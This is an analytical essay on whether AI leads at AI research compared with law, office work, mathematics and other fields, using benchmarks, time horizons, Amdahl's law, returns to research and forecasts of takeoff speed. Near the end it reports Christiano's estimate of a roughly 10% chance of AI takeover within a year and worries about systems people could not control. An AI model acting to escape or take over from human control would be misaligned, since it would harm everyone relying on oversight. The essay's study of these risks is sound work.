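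A score of 75% in law and 50% in AI research wouldn't show that AI was closer to expert level in law, because tests differ in how they score work. Some count only finished tasks, while others give partial credit. Some compare AI with the best of several experts, while others check whether a client would accept the work. Most also leave out the earlier conversations and unclear requests that make up much of a real job.

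### Time horizons in different fields

An AI's time horizon can serve as a common unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it in several fields from nine existing benchmarks, using a simple model of how AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's time horizon and p is its chance of success. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and was about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that value, an AI with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

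In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put this skill about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

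METR's own tasks, which combined ordinary programming with AI research, ranked in the middle of the leading group, so the 2025 data did not show AI research ahead of mathematics or science. But the benchmarks covered very few of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States. METR expected horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

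METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list last updated in May 2026, still relies on that comparison for fields outside software. The closest thing to a successor uses scores instead of time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 fields. One field is recursive self-improvement, and the others include law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and they criticize GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their choice is sensible for tracking the best models, but if AI did better at AI research than at the other ten fields, that would only show it was ahead of other valuable and mostly technical work.

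How the fields rank also depends on the model. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. It scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index compares models with one another, so it can't show how close either model is to a human expert.

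### How far to trust the common unit

The same ratio between two time horizons can represent a large or a small difference in skill. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian didn't study operating a computer, but if the same is true of that skill, part of its 40- to 100-fold gap could close quickly.

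The exact horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could explain a twofold gap between two fields, but not a 40-fold one.

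Horizons estimated from real work are much shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on agents' performance in research at OpenAI and Google. For early September 2026, the extrapolation implied that the best AI could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Even for the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

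One objection to these figures is that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon is therefore a harsh measure of everyday work. Still, a gap this large means we shouldn't compare real AI research with benchmark scores from law or accounting, since real work in those fields is probably much messier than the benchmarks too.

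### Mathematics, programming and forecasting

AI's clearest lead over people is in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps nobody had seriously tried some of them. Later that year they solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the best mathematicians had tried to solve it. AI is therefore above expert level at proving well-defined statements, though Toby Ord's reservation about asking powerful new questions still applies.

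AI has also improved at programming faster than people expected. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, five hours, meaning that it could complete about half of software tasks that take an engineer that long. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

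METR's task times come from skilled professionals who were new to the code they worked on. An engineer who already knew a project would be faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do half of an employee's 12-hour tasks. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

In forecasting, AI has roughly caught up with professionals. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Forecasters may have to wait months to find out who was right, but developers can get results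 sooner by testing a model on old questions that were settled after its training data ends. Forecasting is therefore only limited evidence that AI can progress fast without quick results.

### Professional and freelance work

Results are much more mixed for jobs that involve many kinds of task. ORGWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine-hour workdays, requires agents to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Failing three days in ten would be unacceptable in an employee, but the range of scores shows how quickly the best models have pulled away from the rest.

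AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 real projects on the freelance site Upwork. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the best AI completed 2.5% of projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026.

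Claude Fable 5 holds the July record but attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed all the rest, its rate would have been 14.6%, well above the next model's 8.3%. Part of the gain came from better software around the model, including a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for other models.

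Many of the projects involve 3D modelling, architecture, animation or audio, so a low score partly reflects AI's trouble with images and specialist software. The index is weaker evidence about jobs that consist mostly of reading and writing. We also can't convert its results into a time horizon, because projects that take people longer aren't consistently harder for AI.

Some experienced users think AI is better than these scores suggest. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with important gaps that are now hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. If he is right, AI can't be much better at AI research than at other desk work. But his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using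 a computer is only one task among many.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested AI models on several kinds of its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65% even though the two models scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

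No model met the employee standard in November, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. According to Hong, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve without supervision.

This is some evidence against AI being further ahead at AI research, since the models came closest to a human standard on a task that was mainly analysis. But Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks include little of the experimental work that AI does best.

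### Physical work

AI is still a long way behind at physical work. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a reasonable test for robots, because nearly everyone can do it but it requires handling many different objects precisely. Robots can already do many physical tasks, but mostly in limited settings that are much more predictable than an ordinary home or building site.

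### Where AI research comes in the order

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the tests behind them differ in difficulty.

| Kind of work | Evidence from 2026 | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proving mathematical statements | A Millennium Prize problem and many other open problems solved | Above |
| AI research: improving a clear score in small experiments | Best model 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempts | Above |
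| Forecasting | Statistical tie with professionals; first two places in an open contest | Near |
| Routine programming | About half of self-contained 12-hour tasks completed by March | Near |
| Law, banking and consulting | 75.5% on one test, about 16% on another | Below |
| General office work | 69.6% of simulated workdays completed | Below |
| Epoch AI's own work | No model at employee standard on any task | Below |
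| AI research: open-ended projects | Reviewers rejected both AI papers; agents fell far short of a published method | Below |
| Asking new mathematical questions | Very little sign of it | Below |
| Freelance projects | 16.1% acceptable to a client | Far below |
| Physical work | Many tasks possible, mostly in limited settings | Far below |

The table lists AI research twice because a single rating would hide the difference between its parts. AI is still below expert level at the whole job of AI research, and these tests can't show whether it is closer to that level there than in law or office work. On the scored experiments alone, AI research ranks near the top.

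Comparing AI use across teams at one company avoids the problem of differences between tests. During 2026, researchers at OpenAI increased their use of coding agents faster than the company's other teams did. Everyone there could get the same tools at about the same time, so slow adoption can't easily explain the difference. But a team's use can grow because it has more computing power available, and use doesn't measure how good the results are.

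### Is the lead in AI research or in verifiable work?

The biggest differences in the table are within fields. AI is above expert level at proving theorems but not at asking new mathematical questions, and above expert level at improving a score but not at running an open-ended research project. We would expect this if AI were good at verifiable tasks in general and AI research simply contained many of them.

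Verifiability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI does well. A program can easily check whether an agent clicked the right button, yet models were poor at operating computers in 2025. In one such test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. AI has also become good at some tasks that are hard to score. In a New York Times quiz that Todd cites, readers preferred AI's writing to that of famous authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

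On current evidence, AI does no better at AI research than at other work that is equally easy to verify, so the evidence doesn't show a lead specific to AI research. AI is at least as far ahead in mathematics as in AI research tasks that can be scored, and it has no obvious advantage in open-ended AI research over open-ended work in other fields.

AI could still seem further ahead at AI research than at other work because more of AI research is verifiable. Suppose AI reaches expert level at all verifiable tasks in year 2 and at all other tasks in year 4. If 70% of AI research is verifiable but only 20% of legal work is, then in year 3 AI can do 70% of AI research and 20% of legal work. AI seems far ahead at AI research that year, even though it reaches expert level at all the tasks in both jobs in year 4.

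### Is less verifiable work only two years behind?

How much this matters depends on how long the less verifiable tasks take to catch up. Todd thinks they are only a couple of years behind. In his view, people who expect AI to get stuck on them have confused being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and he finds rapid progress almost everywhere he looks:

- Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked experts and models to score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. On the trend since 2023, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028.
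- GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of Harvey LAB's legal tasks in March 2026. By November GPT-6.2 could do about 16%, and spending on AI for law had roughly tripled during the year.
- The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months.
- About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated. They bring in about 10% of book revenue, compared with almost nothing in 2023.

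Todd also explains why the gap should close. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work, though more slowly, when results take longer to check. Skills learned on verifiable tasks also carry over to less verifiable ones. He expects that if current trends continue for four more years, AI will be superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify. It could take as little as a year if someone discovers a more efficient way for AI to learn, and Todd thinks the search for one is probably a verifiable task itself.

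Todd's examples are good evidence that progress isn't confined to mathematics and coding, but weaker evidence for a gap of two years. Going from nothing to 16% in eight months doesn't show how long the other 84% will take, and book sales measure what people buy rather than how AI compares with good authors. He also cites TasteVal as evidence of progress in research taste, but its tasks have clear scores.

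Charts of AI progress also cover only the work that someone has found a way to score, and developers can train on similar scores. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. The first two are central to AI research, so if AI is slow to improve at them, its progress at AI research could fall behind its progress at other desk work that needs them less.

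### How Christiano's 2022 predictions have done

Christiano offered his predictions in a discussion of the next five years, so some of them still have time to succeed or fail.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will do research much as people do, in small steps and with a lot of human oversight | Right so far |
| AI's usefulness will grow at a continuous rate | Mostly right |
| When AI doubles the pace of AI R&D, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere, and perhaps $1 trillion | Lower figure plausible, $1 trillion unlikely so far |
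| Standard benchmarks will still be a meaningful measure of the pace | Partly right |
| Large laboratories will build the best systems, and new ways to use them will save 2 to 10 times the computing, not 100 | Right about the laboratories, unclear about the savings |
| Most progress will come from bigger models, better data and training goals, steady technical improvements and better teams of models | Right so far |

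The first prediction describes today's agents well. They write programs, run many experiments and mostly recombine known methods, while people set the priorities. But this human oversight may not last. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

No model went from useless to superhuman overnight, but progress has sped up. METR's time horizons are doubling faster than before, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year. Benchmarks were good enough for METR to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, though many of them are close to their limits. Reasoning models made a big difference, but nobody has measured how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect, so the savings from new ways to use large models are hard to judge.

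Christiano's observation that AI was improving at programming about as fast as at other work has held up less well. AI has since become much better at self-contained programming tasks than at freelance projects or office work. But AI has an equally large lead in mathematics, which suggests that its lead in programming has little to do with AI improving itself.

### Has AI produced $1 trillion of value elsewhere?

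The $1 trillion prediction is hard to score because its starting condition is only roughly met. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for Anthropic alone, and not all of the increase is due to AI.

Estimates of AI's value elsewhere are even rougher. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes a working paper based on a survey of executives in several countries. The executives thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6% in total. In the US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, 0.6% is about $180 billion. The same gain across the world economy, at roughly $115 trillion, would be about $700 billion. The true global figure is probably lower, because companies in poorer countries use AI less. The World Bank found that 23% of formal firms in India use it, compared with 43% in the United States.

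Company spending gives another estimate. American executives in the same survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If all private employers spent that much on each of their roughly 135 million workers, the total would be $270 billion. But the companies in the survey may spend more than most, and spending isn't the same as value. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at the 493 S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. A gain of 0.6% spread over three years would be hard to detect in such data, so Slok's result doesn't rule it out.

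Christiano's minimum of hundreds of billions of dollars is therefore plausible, but his median of $1 trillion looks too high for 2026. The executives expected a further 0.6 points a year over the next three years. If they are right, by 2029 AI would add about $720 billion a year to a US economy of today's size.

The comparison is imprecise in other ways too. Christiano meant systems technically similar to those speeding up AI research, while the executives may have counted older kinds of AI. Most of the gains they reported must have come from models much weaker than the ones Anthropic's researchers now use. Productivity figures, though, miss much of the value people get from using AI for free. A shortfall from $1 trillion could be due to slow adoption as easily as to AI being further ahead at AI research.

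## What depends on whether AI research leads?

If AI becomes good at AI R&D well before other work, it could become extremely capable while most people's jobs have changed little. If it becomes good at both at about the same time, it will already have changed much of the economy by the time it can run its own development. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* names two speeds that can differ. "Capabilities takeoff speed" is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes the human level, and "impact takeoff speed" is how quickly its effects on the world grow.

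### How much warning would there be?

Christiano expected large economic effects to come early. He set out this view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisited some of Hanson's arguments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes over 20 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, roughly twice China's rate during its boom.

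Christiano reasoned that someone would build a fairly powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. If the incredibly powerful one could double world output in a year, the weaker one might raise growth to 50% a year, and he thought the weaker one would probably come years earlier. Although this is usually called "slow takeoff", it means that AI transforms the world sooner, because weaker systems are enough to do it.

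In that world, anyone could see the warning signs in growth figures, company accounts and unemployment statistics. Governments could learn from accidents with weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. They would also have to make decisions during an economic upheaval.

If AI R&D leads by a lot, the early signs will appear inside a few companies. Suppose AI takes over all AI research in January and surpasses experts in every other field by December. A government that waits for a tenth of office workers to lose their jobs might not start preparing until November. It would have done better to watch the AI companies' own documents. In early November 2026, Cotra noted that Anthropic had said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the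 fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's estimate that its progress has roughly doubled.

Even a doubled pace of progress may be a late sign that AI improvements are amplifying one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this feedback can start before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without this feedback. It would therefore help to measure the feedback directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that AI companies could safely publish, including how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

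### Why a lead may not be enough

AI could be far ahead at most of AI research and still speed it up only modestly. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 10, AI that covers half of the work (p = 0.5) makes research 1.8 times as fast, and AI that covers 80% makes it 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the figures would rise only to 2 and 5.

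Automating the last few tasks has a large effect on the overall speed-up. If AI went from covering 80% of the work to covering 95%, still at ten times the speed, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 6.9. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then a sharp acceleration when AI took over the final tasks, even if AI's skills had improved smoothly.

The formula assumes that researchers can't work around the slow part, but in practice they may be able to, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. How far this works depends on how well computing power and thought can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but two versions of their model gave conflicting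 results.

Similar arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. Suppose two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total computing needed falls only by about half, because the other step still uses as much as before. Some improvements also have a limit. If a kernel already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts that are easiest to verify, which they think is likely to produce "growth spurts" that fade once those parts stop being the constraint. If AI's lead is confined to easily scored research, it could produce only a spurt of this kind.

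### Returns to research

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Each time its software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the easiest improvements have already been made. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it.

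If the return is 2, the next doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 1.4. Effort now accumulates twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If the return is 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months, return of 2 | Months, return of 1 | Months, return of 0.5 |
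|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| **Total** | **34** | **60** | **372** |

AI improves AI in all three columns, but progress accelerates only in the first. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* makes the same point about feedback loops in general, which accelerate progress only if each doubling takes less time than the last. At a return of 2, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 41 months. But the fifth doubling would take only as long as a typical training run, so it would be hard for progress to get much faster after that.

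The real return is probably close enough to 1 to leave the answer open. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which implies a return above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

They then ask whether progress could already accelerate without more people or chips, even though AI does only part of the research. They measure AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research productivity would also have to double over those 4.5 points for progress to keep its pace, or rise about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that productivity has risen 9% per point since coding agents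 appeared, so a 4.5-point improvement makes researchers only about 1.5 times as productive. By these estimates, progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

The result could easily go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If that is right and nothing else changes, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the 9% already exceeds it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's contributors wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

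None of these calculations includes the date when AI matches bookkeepers. If AI led at research by five years but the return was 0.5, progress would slow after AI took over the research.

### How takeoff could be fast without a lead

AI could also improve very quickly if it were no better at AI R&D than at other work, or even worse. High returns to research would speed up progress once AI took it over, whenever that happened. Before then, an AI that is good at bookkeeping, law and sales could earn revenue to pay for chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can in principle sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. They expect such economic loops to be slower than the loop through research, though a single company can already spend its growing revenue on chips.

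Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff includes both routes. In the model, an AI's ability depends on its "effective compute", the computing used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up progress in chips and software. Davidson tracked tasks in AI R&D separately from tasks in the wider economy, and expected AI to automate AI R&D first.

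Whether AI research leads affects how fast takeoff appears. In one version of his estimates, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year. He gave about a 10% chance that it would go from 20% to 100% of AI R&D that quickly. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress would be faster from the start of that period. People watching only the wider economy would therefore see a more sudden takeoff than people inside the AI labs.

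### Would skill at AI research spread to everything else?

Whether AI research leads matters much more if an AI that is excellent at AI research can soon make AI excellent at medicine, law and management. Patel thinks it can, because better learning methods are general. He points out that GPT-6 is still narrow in one sense, because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks the resulting systems would be general in the way people are.

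Reed expects a much less impressive result, which he calls a "Goodhart singularity". Automated researchers in a data centre would keep raising their test scores, but much of the gain would disappear outside the laboratory. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the material for their models to practise most jobs. For example, he doubts that any of them has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

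Better algorithms would learn more from less data, but Reed argues that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. He says simulations wouldn't supply the data either, because success in a market depends on what millions of people want, which they reveal only through their choices. He compares the problem to the board game Twilight Imperium, where the detailed strategies he spends weeks preparing prove useless within minutes of playing real opponents.

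A stronger reply is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns on the job as quickly as a person does, so it wouldn't need to know everything before it was deployed. Reed doubts they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is a real difficulty, but games, mathematics, programming and old forecasting questions already offer many kinds of problem. A method that let a system learn all of them quickly would probably help with other work too.

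I think Reed's argument is best at showing that a general learning method isn't the same as knowledge of a particular job.

Even a brilliant graduate needs months to learn how a hospital or a bank works, and an AI might too. But once one copy had learned, every other copy could have the same knowledge. Reed gives good reasons to expect superhuman management to come later than superhuman AI research, but no reason to expect a delay of decades.

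Cunningham and colleagues allow for either outcome. They separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones don't. They admit that this division is too neat. The narrow group would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and progress there might eventually carry over to work that is harder to verify.

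Reed concludes that if AI needs real-world practice, as he believes, policies that focus on laboratories' internal work may be misdirected, and hospitals, manufacturers and armies with useful data have more bargaining power than they realize. Relying on this would be risky, because a system could be dangerous long before it was a good manager. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that would leave people very little chance of controlling it.

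### How soon do forecasters expect it?

After reading METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters came to think that AI might automate its own development within about a year. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling its pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Months of fast progress have also used up the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times.

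That is much more than the 3.5 times given by Greenblatt's formula, which omits the first and last of these steps. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers must be 6.3 times as fast if labour and experiments have equal weight, but only 3.7 times as fast if labour has a weight of 0.7. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, although people have overestimated such gains before.

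Cotra then points out that better AI should speed up researchers further, which would produce better AI sooner. If this acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation requires each gain to make the next one come faster. With Cunningham and colleagues' rough numbers, this condition is close to the boundary between holding and failing.

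The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion by several methods. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

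| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 |

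The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implies. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of the model's cases. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

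They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. So they expect AI research to lead, but perhaps only by months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and suggests that many people are now changing their forecasts in ways that earlier evidence already justified.

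In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI achieves perhaps ten years of progress in six months by making much better use of a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

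They disagreed more about dates than about what to do. Erdil's median for full automation of work is 2040, but both thought that even the lower probability was high enough that society needs a serious plan. Erdil also expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. If it could do so without long practice on each game, that would support Patel's view that general learning is improving, even if no singularity followed.

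### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano now sounds much more like the people he used to argue with. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he gave his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, he puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer to 10% than 1%. He thinks the risk is significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because he fears that a company that held back a dangerous system might otherwise have it stolen.

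Christiano's main short-term worry is the automation of AI development, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. In 2022 he asked why AI should be especially good at AI research, but this worry doesn't depend on AI research being automated before other work. He expects systems that are much better than people at almost everything, and AI could overtake researchers, lawyers and accountants within the same few months.

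His forecasting method hasn't changed much either. In 2022, he already wanted to forecast takeoff from the pace of progress. That pace has since increased, and he has shortened his forecast. He also never ruled out a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave it about a one-in-three chance even when he was the best-known defender of the gradual view.

His expectation that the economy would change first is harder to defend. World output hasn't come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, his 2018 prediction would probably fail, unless factories and mines took so long to expand that world output still doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Suppose the outcome he gives a one-in-three chance in the coming year would always count as a fast takeoff, and his old one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff still applies otherwise. The total chance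 of a fast takeoff would then be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or about 56%, making it more likely than a gradual one.

Patel also asked him why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that progress had doubled. We would expect that pattern if AI were pulling ahead at research while the rest of the economy changed slowly, but it could also occur because customers are slow to adopt AI.
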